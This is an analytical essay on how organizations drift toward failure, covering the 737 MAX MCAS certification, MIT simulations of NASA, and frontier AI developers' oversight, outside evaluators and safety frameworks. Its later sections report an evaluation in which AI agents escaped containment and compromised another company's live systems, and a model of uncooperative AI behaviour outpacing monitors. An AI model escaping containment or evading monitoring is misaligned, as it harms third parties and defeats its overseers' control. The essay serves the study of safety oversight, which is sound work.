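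Rae and colleagues extend the criticism of weak evidence to the whole field, including the behavioural safety programmes that Cooper considers well supported. They find many publications on every theory but few tests of interventions, and most of those tests are poor. They conclude that researchers have no empirical basis for preferring one way of managing safety to another. Two of these critics, Rae and Provan, also contribute to resilience engineering. In the same year, they joined Woods and Dekker in writing *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020), on how resilience engineering can transform safety practice.

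Rae and colleagues take their standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged a line of research by whether its successive theories make new predictions, at least some of which come true. Newton's physics did well by this standard when astronomers used it to predict undiscovered planets, but badly when its defenders added one assumption after another to try to explain Mercury's orbit. Lakatos called research degenerate when its supporters mostly make such adjustments, and Rae and colleagues apply the word to safety science. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, reviewed three of the field's debates, including the one between normal accident theory and high reliability theory, and found their core arguments "remarkably stable" over the years.

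An early reviewer of the manifesto suggested applying Rasmussen's model to safety researchers. They are under pressure to publish, they favor surveys and accident reports because these are easier, and only mutual criticism counters these pressures. The comparison is apt, but a model that fits ferries, hospitals and academic journals this easily needs to make a prediction that could turn out wrong.

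### A study that could count against drift

Rae and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reliably measure the likelihood of most kinds of accident, and they advise testing mechanisms instead of making broad causal claims. Parts of the theory of drift are easy to test. Sedlar and colleagues propose experiments with invented scenarios, which could show whether people become more willing to repeat a shortcut after it has gone unpunished. Creedy, in one of the papers they reviewed, observed that people often depart from procedure more as time passes since the last incident. Researchers could check this in maintenance records without waiting for a disaster.

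To test whether drift explains accidents, researchers could take 50 chemical plants that had a serious accident and match each with a plant of similar age, size and technology that did not have one over the same period. They would define erosion of safety margins in advance, for example as lengthening the interval between valve tests without new evidence to support the change. Assessors who did not know which plants had accidents would then rate records from both groups, ending a year before the accident in each pair.

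Suppose the assessors found erosion in 45 of the 50 plants that had accidents and 30 of the 50 that did not. If erosion were equally common in both groups, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The odds of erosion would be 9 to 1 in the first group and 1.5 to 1 in the second. Their ratio is 6, which matches the sixfold difference in risk in the hypothetical industry. The researchers would have found it without following thousands of plants.

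Such a result would not show that erosion caused the accidents, because a company short of money might both postpone its valve tests and train its operators badly. A company with 40 plants could address this by restoring the original test interval at 20 randomly chosen plants. Accidents would be too rare to compare, but after two years engineers could test the relief valves at all 40 plants and count how many stuck. If the plants with the longer interval had no more stuck valves than the others, the longer interval had not reduced the safety margin the valves provide.

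The matched study would count against the theory if the assessors found erosion equally often in both groups. Erosion might still be necessary for some accidents, as oxygen is for fires, but it would not explain why one plant had an accident and its match did not. If the assessors found more erosion in the plants that failed but could not use it to identify those plants better than chance, that would be evidence against the claim that people can recognize dangerous drift in time. Defenders of the theory could always say that the other plants were drifting too and had not failed yet, so the researchers would have to set the follow-up period before looking at the results.

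## Drift during design and certification

Most of the evidence on drift comes from operations such as maintaining a chemical plant, sailing a ferry, greasing a jackscrew or caring for patients. But an organization can also use up a safety margin earlier, while its engineers are designing a product and a regulator is deciding whether to approve it.

### How development differs from operation

Someone who suspects drift in a running plant can compare current practice with the original design. During development, the design keeps changing, so there is no fixed standard to compare it with, and a change that reduces the margin looks like ordinary progress.

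Developers also have little operating experience to learn from. NASA's engineers could examine O-rings from 24 shuttle flights, but a team designing a new aircraft has only calculations, simulators and test flights. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), a study of NASA's plans for new spacecraft, points out that the consequences of neglecting safety during development are less visible than those of missing a deadline or overspending. Managers may therefore be tempted to sacrifice safety to protect the schedule, and inspectors can do little to add safety to a system once it is in service.

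Safety analysis also has to be done before engineers settle the design. A late inspection of a jackscrew can still find a worn nut. If a safety analysis is late, however, engineers must either redo the design or waive the requirement it fails to meet. A waiver keeps the project on schedule, but operators may have to work around the problem for as long as the system is in use.

Finally, requirements change during development. Dulac and colleagues warn of "asynchronous evolution", in which a team changes one part of a system without making the necessary changes to related parts. For example, the European rocket Ariane 5 flew a different path from Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's inertial reference software, which tracks a vehicle's motion.

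### How MCAS grew

Boeing's 737 MAX was a modified version of an aircraft regulators first certified in 1967. In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it did not have time to design a new aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737. The previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so engineers mounted the new ones further forward and higher.

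This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In one high-speed test manoeuvre, pilots felt the control column slacken, although the US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires a smooth response. To fix this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

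On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave an angle-of-attack reading that was too high soon after takeoff from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control, and all 189 on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

The table follows the committee's account of how MCAS developed. The "authorized representatives" are Boeing employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf.

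| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to react to an unintended MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | The committee finds no evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system | An authorized representative agrees |
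| December 2015 | An authorized representative asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | MCAS still depends on one sensor when the aircraft enters service |
| March 2016 | Two senior managers approve greater authority for MCAS at low speed | Boeing does not analyse the effects of failures again |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorized representative raises concerns about faulty sensor readings | Colleagues discount them |
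| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft | Airlines begin flying it two months later |

In March 2016, Boeing increased MCAS's authority, meaning its power to move the stabilizer, to meet FAA requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall, when its wings lose lift. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, explaining that the system "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA officials who agreed to this learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Either way, the sequence was a case of asynchronous evolution, because MCAS had changed without a corresponding change in the failure analysis or the FAA's understanding.

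MCAS is only a partial example of drift. Boeing increased the system's authority in one substantial redesign rather than a long series of small steps, and it had recorded the danger of a slow pilot reaction more than three years earlier. At least six internal documents repeated that finding between 2015 and 2018. The redesign therefore reduced a margin that was already thin, on Boeing's evidence.

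### One sensor and two pilots

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so in practice the pilots were the second safeguard. The committee traces this choice to faulty assumptions, including that pilots would correct any malfunction. Boeing also had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have drawn more attention from the FAA.

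FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds, less than half the time Boeing's test pilot took. Airline pilots were at a disadvantage compared with the test pilot because most did not know MCAS existed. The official Lion Air investigation noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, which moves the stabilizer more slowly.

The safety of the design depended heavily on how often pilots could recover. If a sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, and pilots fail to recover from one in a thousand of these, false readings cause one crash in 100 million flights. The committee describes three flights on which a false reading triggered MCAS, and two of them crashed. On the third, flown by the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut electrical power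 to the stabilizer. Three flights are far too few for a reliable estimate, but if pilots failed two times in three, the same rate of false readings would cause one crash in 150,000 flights.

Other safeguards were missing. An alert should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of the aircraft it did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. The FAA had also accepted Boeing's argument that a modern alerting system, which helps pilots deal with several warnings at once, would be impractical and too expensive for the 737 MAX.

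Boeing had a financial reason to keep the differences between the 737 MAX and the previous model small. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting about MCAS, employees also feared that calling it a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact".

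In Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, cost and schedule influenced engineers without anyone consciously trading safety for them. The Boeing case differs because employees recorded in these minutes a commercial reason for how they described MCAS. Their description was technically accurate, however, and Boeing told the committee that its staff had repeatedly identified MCAS to the FAA as new. The committee found it difficult to know whether Boeing had intended to deceive pilots or had shown poor judgement.

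### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employed its authorized representatives, but they were supposed to represent the FAA when they checked a design. Delegation gives the work to people who know the aircraft well, but it also puts designers and checkers under the same employer and the same deadlines, so the check is less independent than it appears. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

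The representatives noticed problems with MCAS. In 2016, one asked about its reliance on a single sensor, and another concern was whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result. But the 2016 concerns did not reach the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four had reported the simulator result. Some of these omissions broke no rule. The representatives had enough expertise to ask the right questions but could let a matter drop once their colleagues had dismissed it.

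The FAA received some information about MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded that it was fragmented and went to disconnected groups within the agency. The panel believed that if the FAA had had all the details, it would probably have required a formal paper on the unusual use of the stabilizer. Such a paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

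Information was also scattered inside Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, helped approve the redesign in March 2016 but told the committee that the decision was based on the engineers' advice. At the time, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found a slow response catastrophic. Similarly, several people approved Alaska Airlines' greasing interval, assuming that someone else had checked the details.

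Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgements about motives therefore warrant some caution. Its chronology is better supported because it draws heavily on Boeing's emails and presentations. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim, so FAA engineers did not discuss it in detail.

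### Simulating the shuttle programme

Nancy Leveson's group at MIT tried to find dangerous patterns in NASA's organization before they led to an accident. The group treated NASA as a control structure, in which each level limits what the level below can do. Congress sets budgets and broad goals, NASA's leaders turn these into policies, and project managers impose requirements on engineers and contractors. Reports about progress and problems travel back up. In Leveson's theory, accidents happen when this control is inadequate, such as when managers receive no reports of a growing problem.

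Dulac, Leveson and colleagues then used system dynamics to study how such a structure weakens (*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, 2005). They began with a simple model of the loss of *Columbia*, in which successful launches raise expectations and so increase the pressure to launch more often. Success also makes people complacent, and they put less effort into safety. Accidents usually take years to follow, so managers see no harm from the first cuts and make more. The simulated risk rose and fell in cycles, and it crept up unnoticed while the programme seemed highly successful.

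A larger model combined nine parts, including launch rates, staff skills and the ageing of the shuttles. In one experiment, the simulated NASA gave more and more work to contractors. Risk changed little until NASA could no longer oversee and integrate their work, then rose steeply. If delegated certification works the same way, a regulator could delegate a little more each year without visible harm and wrongly conclude that the next increase would be safe too.

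NASA also asked the group to assess its planned Independent Technical Authority. The *Columbia* accident investigators had recommended such a body so that decisions about technical requirements and waivers would not depend on a project's budget or schedule. The group's hazard analysis identified about 250 risks, such as pressure to weaken standards over time. The group then ran its model 200 times, varying the authority's characteristics by up to 30% in either direction.

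In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although it slowly lost influence as people came to regard safety as a solved problem. In the other runs, it was effective at first and then collapsed. It had too few resources or too little power, serious incidents became frequent, and overwhelmed staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttles flying. Under the model's assumptions, then, an independent checker can also drift.

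In the simulations, waivers were a late warning sign because they accumulated only after risk had risen. The number of problems under investigation rose at the same time as risk, so the researchers considered it a promising leading indicator, though a measure that rises with risk gives little advance warning. NASA's record also gives reason to doubt this indicator, since anomaly reports declined before both shuttle disasters.

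### Simulating a programme under development

The shuttle was already flying, but NASA next asked the group to model the part of the agency developing new spacecraft. NASA had not developed a vehicle for launching and landing astronauts since the 1970s, so it had little recent data. The researchers interviewed 44 employees in 41 sessions at four NASA sites. They asked which factors most affected safety and who should be responsible for particular safety tasks, a question on which employees sometimes disagreed. In 38 of the sessions, they also showed employees part of the model and asked for corrections.

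In the model's central loop, managers press staff to work faster when a project falls behind. In one demonstration, a project had 1,000 tasks to complete in 100 months and lost a fifth of its workforce capacity after month 30. It would finish about 17 months late if managers did nothing, but with only the central loop operating, sustained pressure could bring it back on schedule.

Other loops undo this gain. Tired employees work more slowly and make mistakes that need correcting. Under pressure, managers also give less priority to safety analysis and to checking that the parts work together, because these produce no visible hardware. Engineers then make decisions without good safety information, and more of their designs need rework. When Dulac and colleagues added the loss of safety work to the demonstration, the share of tasks needing rework rose about tenfold.

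Rework accumulates because a corrected task can fail its review again. If a share *r* of tasks fails each time, the average number of attempts per task is:

attempts per task = 1 / (1 − *r*)

With a hypothetical failure rate of 3%, a project needs about 1,031 attempts to complete 1,000 tasks. At 30%, it needs about 1,429. A manager who postpones safety analysis to save time may therefore lose more time later.

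### The effects of different policies

The full model scored each simulated programme on safety as well as cost and schedule.

| Policy or condition | Schedule and cost | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong schedule pressure | Completion time changes by less than 2%, with little effect on cost | Much lower |
| Higher priority for safety analyses | Cost falls because there is less rework | Much higher |
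| More influence for safety staff | Slightly later and more expensive | Much higher |
| Respected technical leaders in safety jobs | Little effect | Much higher |
| Larger reserves of time and resources | Earlier completion | Higher |
| Frequent small changes to requirements | Later and more expensive | Lower |

The result for small changes is the most relevant to drift. In one run, NASA changed less than 2% of the requirements every year, and in another it changed less than 20% every five years. The yearly changes did almost as much harm as the larger ones, even though they added up to less than 10% over five years.

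Some of the other results are less impressive because of how the safety score is defined. The score combines how often engineers use hazard analyses in the design, how good those analyses are, and how much of the design fully meets its safety requirements, so a policy that produces better safety analyses raises the score by definition. Dulac and colleagues caution that the score is not inversely proportional to the likelihood of accidents and advise against focusing on exact numbers.

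The finding about schedule pressure avoids this circularity because completion time is not part of the safety score. However, the finding depends on how much rework the pressure causes. The researchers based this relationship on interviews and earlier project studies because the new programme had hardly any record of its own.

### Case evidence and simulation compared

The House investigation established facts that a simulation could not, such as who approved the MCAS redesign, what they knew, and that no new failure analysis followed. It also supports the fairly strong causal claim that a single false reading would not have triggered MCAS on either flight if the system had activated only when both sensors agreed. But the committee studied only an aircraft that had crashed, so its report cannot show how much delegated certification or commercial pressure generally adds to the risk.

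With a model, researchers can easily isolate one factor, such as schedule pressure, by simulating the same programme twice and changing only that factor. But the result follows from their assumptions, and a model built from interviews at NASA may not apply to a company like Boeing. The US government cancelled NASA's programme in 2010, so nobody could compare the simulated outcomes with the finished spacecraft in service.

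The MIT group's simulations can still help in choosing what to measure in a real programme. Dulac and colleagues recommend checking whether safety analyses influence design decisions, and counting waived requirements and overruled safety decisions. At Boeing, a count of design changes made without a new failure analysis would have included the MCAS redesign a year before certification. Researchers could collect the same count from many completed aircraft programmes, including those with good safety records, and test whether aircraft with higher counts had more serious design faults in service.

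## Applying the drift argument to AI developers

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, never really leaves the development stage. Its engineers are building the next model while customers use the current one, so they always have a changing design and little operating experience. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the structure of such companies predisposes them to drift toward failure, however capable their models become. This warning concerns the organizations, whereas most warnings about AI concern what the models might do. It implies that a developer could complete every test and review it has promised and still cause a disaster, much as NASA followed its own rules before *Challenger*.

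### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them

Barkett and colleagues base their argument on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. They take four mechanisms from research on such disasters: production pressure, false assurance from past success, the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, and the erosion of independent oversight as regulators and companies grow closer. They find all four in AI companies today, but their evidence varies a good deal in quality.

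AI developers are probably under production pressure, since a handful of companies compete and the American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a matter of national strength. Barkett and colleagues make the stronger claim that people who argue for caution at these companies now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did the evening before the *Challenger* launch. They cite a 2014 book, a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, a 2018 paper on race rhetoric and a 2025 paper on collaboration between developers. The first three appeared before any company sold a general-purpose model like today's, so they can only predict a shift in the burden of proof, not document it. In NASA's case, an engineer testified about a particular meeting. Comparable evidence from an AI company would be a record of what safety staff had to show before the company delayed a release.

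A run of safe releases is weak evidence that the next will be safe, as NASA's 24 safe flights were. Even 30 releases without a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about 10% per release, at 95% confidence, and earlier releases are an imperfect guide because each new model can do more than the last. It is unclear how far developers rely on such a record. Barkett and colleagues argue that companies treat benchmark scores (results on standardized tests) and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, but they support this mainly with general surveys and critiques of AI testing. They also cite OpenAI's report that its agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026 and compromised another company's live systems. The incident is good evidence that containment was too weak, but not that past success had reassured OpenAI.

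The main evidence for structural secrecy is that safety researchers have resigned and publicly complained that their employers put products first. The three whom the paper discusses by name, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all left OpenAI, so their agreement is weak evidence about other developers. People who leave over safety are also more likely to have grievances than those who stay. And a resignation in protest may have a cause other than structural secrecy. Leike was an executive as well as the head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. If someone that senior raised a concern and was overruled, leaders had the information and chose not to act on it. At NASA, by contrast, the Rogers Commission found that the officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings.

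The fourth mechanism has the best evidence, because anyone can check it. Developers write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether the results permit a release. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing employees certifying their own company's aircraft. But Boeing's regulator had once done more of the checking itself, whereas frontier AI never had a strong independent regulator, so "erosion" is the wrong word. An industry with weak oversight from the start has not drifted into that state, though it may be just as dangerous.

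The paper also argues that AI is in a worse position because mechanisms that appeared one at a time in the earlier disasters now appear together. But Vaughan and the Rogers Commission documented production pressure, false assurance and structural secrecy in the same *Challenger* decision. The paper gives a better reason for concern when it notes that none of the leading developers is much more than a decade old. NASA and Boeing drifted despite long-established procedures, and AI companies are still writing theirs.

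### Safe components in an unsafe system

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines many of the same disasters but puts more weight on how parts of a system interact. The title refers to the "area under the curve", a common measure of a model's performance, and to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety. A high score for fairness or refusing harmful requests describes the model, which is one component of the system. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what other software it controls, and what the people around it have an incentive to ignore.

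One example is an American healthcare model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they used past spending to measure how ill people were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Testing its spending predictions would not have revealed the problem, because the model could have predicted spending perfectly and still done this harm. Adding a filter to check a model's outputs does not remove the risk, because the filter is another component that can interact with the rest of the system in unexpected ways. A similar interaction caused the Mars Polar Lander to crash, although every part worked as specified.

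Kroll and colleagues also write that in companies that are always in a rush, people often make up for delays by cutting into safety margins. An organization can also move the limit itself, as Silicon Valley Bank did. When a stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would expose the bank to losses, its risk department changed core assumptions in the test. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. An AI developer that gets an alarming test result will also be tempted to revise the test. Sometimes it will be right to do so, because tests can be faulty, so it helps to decide beforehand what result would stop a release.

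Software companies already use an approach called site reliability engineering to limit outages. Leaders agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and a team that exceeds this "error budget" may have to postpone its next launch. Managers can often override the rule, but they must then explain themselves in a formal review. Kroll and colleagues note that the approach works partly because outages damage a company's own reputation. An AI developer has less reason to adopt such a limit when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

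Older disasters support the lesson about components well, but the paper says less about frontier developers. Its detailed AI cases come mostly from healthcare, social media and driverless cars. It also rejects talk of existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end people's control over their future. It objects to treating AI as a disaster in itself, or worrying about hypothetical inventions, when this draws attention away from how harm arises in particular existing systems.

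This rejection does not follow from the safety science. An engineer can analyse how people might lose control of a powerful model in the same way as a misdirected medical budget, by asking what each part does and who could intervene. Barkett and colleagues draw on much of the same research and conclude that a large AI failure might be impossible to recover from. Kroll and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to analyses that consider only the model. The July 2026 incident partly supports both sides. The danger came from agents interacting with their test environment, but the agents did escape human control for a time.

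### Rasmussen's boundaries at an AI developer

Rasmussen's three boundaries have fairly natural counterparts at an AI company.

| Boundary | What lies beyond it | Pressure away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic failure | Computing and staff cost more than customers and investors will pay | Release sooner and spend less on tests that bring in no revenue |
| Unacceptable workload | Staff have more model behaviour to review than they can manage | Review fewer outputs, or let other models do the checking |
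| Accident boundary | People lose control of a model, or someone uses it to cause mass harm | Only the pressure that people deliberately create |

Cutting a week of testing saves money and reduces safety, and migration toward the safety limit requires both. Commercial pressure may also move a developer away from the limit, because customers will pay for a more reliable model and reliability may also prevent accidents.

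Rasmussen's diagram fits AI developers less well when it comes to the accident boundary. In the diagram, that boundary stays roughly where it is while the organization moves, but each new AI model may move the boundary itself. In a hypothetical example, the accident boundary is at 100 and the developer's accepted limit is at 80. Each new model can do more damage under the same safeguards, which brings the boundary 7 units closer. After three models the boundary is at 79, so a developer operating at 80 would be past it, even though everyone still treats 80 as safe.

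Cook and Rasmussen describe an accepted limit that gradually moves outward, but in this example nobody has relaxed anything, so an auditor looking for loosened rules would find none. Woods made a similar point about plants whose surroundings change. Better safeguards can also move the boundary outward, so the developer has to work out which way the boundary has moved for each model.

A second difficulty is that normalization of deviance requires a standard from which people depart. NASA had one, since the shuttle's designers intended that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no mature standard and argue that industry practice becomes the baseline instead, so practices that ought to look deviant become normal. This may be right, but the claim is hard to test unless someone first says what the standard should have been. Developers could set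 narrow standards, such as "an agent under test never reaches an outside system", which is as definite as NASA's rule about gas and lets engineers count the exceptions.

Third, researchers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate where the boundary lies. There are also too few frontier developers for the matched comparisons that could test the drift argument in chemical plants. Suppose three of six developers had a serious accident, and researchers found eroded margins at exactly those three. Even if eroded margins were unrelated to accidents, the three developers with eroded margins would be the same three that had accidents one time in 20. For now, researchers have to study near misses and individual decisions instead.

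### A simulation of oversight falling behind

EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a simulation that partly fills this gap. It tracks how much of the work AI systems do in building their successors is cooperative and how much is uncooperative. Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a thorough later audit would flag it and it tends to reproduce itself in the next generation of models. The uncooperative share starts at 5%, and the group treats anything above 10% as high risk, so the initial margin is 5 percentage points.

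Two steady processes use it up. Cooperative systems and people accidentally create some uncooperative behaviour, which the group calls leakage. Automation also opens up new ways to fail that existing monitors do not cover. If humans do little of the work, and uncooperative systems are few and do little to evade monitoring, the model's equations imply that in the long run:

share of misbehaviour observed ≈ monitoring growth / (monitoring growth + growth in new ways to fail)

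If the two rates are equal, monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, which is the group's central assumption for today. To catch 80%, monitoring would have to grow four times as fast as new ways to fail.

A developer sees only the misbehaviour it catches. If 5% of an AI's work is uncooperative and the developer catches half of that, the measured rate is 2.5%. If the true rate rose to 6.25% and the developer caught only 40% of it, the measured rate would still be 2.5%, although a quarter of the margin would be gone. In the group's simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rises with the true rate, but every safe path has a dangerous counterpart with almost the same observed misbehaviour.

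Under the model's central assumptions, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%. Halving the leakage, or detecting and repairing misbehaviour three to six times as effectively, would keep it just under 10%. The forecast therefore can't be more reliable than the estimate of leakage, which is based on weak proxies. The 10% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, and the model treats all misbehaviour seen today as self-reproducing, which the group says is not yet true.

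The simulation covers only part of Rasmussen's model. It has a margin and something like a gradient, but it holds policy and safety effort fixed, so no manager cuts testing to meet a deadline. It describes how a developer could lose margin without such pressure. Adding commercial pressure would mean letting monitoring effort fall as competition increases, and estimating by how much. EleutherAI also suggests retesting old models with newer methods to measure how much misbehaviour the original tests missed. This measurement does not depend on its forecasts.

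### Drift or learning

Barkett and colleagues raise the best objection to their own argument. They concede that "consistency is not proof", because researchers' resignations, revised safety policies and gaps between test results and real behaviour are also consistent with a company that is learning under difficult conditions. They propose comparing the dates of the resignations with those of policy changes and competitive events. This would be better than treating each resignation as a separate warning, though former colleagues may have influenced one another's accounts.

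The comparison with other industries is weaker than Barkett and colleagues suggest. They cite a review of 33 studies by Sedlar and colleagues as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector examined. But the review did not show how often organizations with eroded margins stay safe, so it doesn't indicate how much erosion at an AI developer would raise the risk of an accident.

Barkett and colleagues also accept that AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA, the nuclear regulator or Boeing were at comparable stages. AI companies employ large safety teams, and some publicize the dangers of their products. They answer that awareness does not help if the structures that cause drift remain. NASA's history partly supports this. Vaughan's book on *Challenger* appeared in 1996, but NASA kept treating the loss of insulating foam as tolerable until it destroyed *Columbia* in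 2003. Still, one relapse does not show that awareness is useless, and a company that expects to drift can set up checks that NASA lacked.

One of the paper's answers to criticism goes too far. An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, while AI failures are harder to define and see. The paper acknowledges this difference but argues that, if anything, it heightens the concern. Poor visibility is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence of drift, because if visible and invisible anomalies both supported the theory, no observation could count against it.

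### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, as some banks do for supervisors. Such access could act as a counter-gradient to commercial pressure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work on these terms by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had workspace and equipment at Anthropic.

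Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, under earlier terms, the company could have blocked their review or removed any part of it, though it made no redactions. They had worked only from an internal version of the company's risk report. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much deeper access and learned more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

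The access produced a public disagreement. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the danger that AI would automate AI research. METR's evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but wrote in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR published its doubts, whereas some of the doubts that Boeing's authorized representatives had about MCAS never reached the regulator. In Rasmussen's terms, publishing such doubts does more to show where the operating point lies than to push it back.

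However, outsiders cannot check the reasoning. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter to supply the full report or the missing information because it could help other developers move faster. White acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to look for models that try to subvert human control. They need to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees it has not approved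 in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for such work and that the company expects to deepen the relationships.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn from the report about any serious problem it found in one of them. The complete findings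 go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and can say publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic who lacks independence, relevant information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. Of these four conditions, the assessors best meet the one for information, and they meet it better at Anthropic than at OpenAI. They work for other organizations, so a developer cannot dismiss them as it could an employee, but it can decline to renew the arrangement.

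Independence is more doubtful. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is the main difference from a bank supervisor, who works for the state. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have access without needing a developer's cooperation, which neither company's arrangement provides.

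Influence is the hardest to judge so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because OpenAI held them voluntarily, but considers them a retreat from Altman's promise. A voluntary check is exposed to the same commercial pressure as the work it examines, and in the MIT group's simulations of NASA, even an independent authority lost influence over time. The assessors' terms make this drift easier to notice than most. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. If it does the same after the fuller assessment planned for 2027, readers can check whether refusals and redactions are increasing.

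## Margins in AI developers' safety frameworks

Outside assessors need a limit to judge a developer's operating point against. For now, developers write those limits themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. METR proposed the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine described capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

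### How a threshold gets a buffer

A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model might have, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place when a model reaches the threshold, so the threshold is an accepted limit. Nobody knows exactly how capable a poorly protected model would have to be to cause a disaster.

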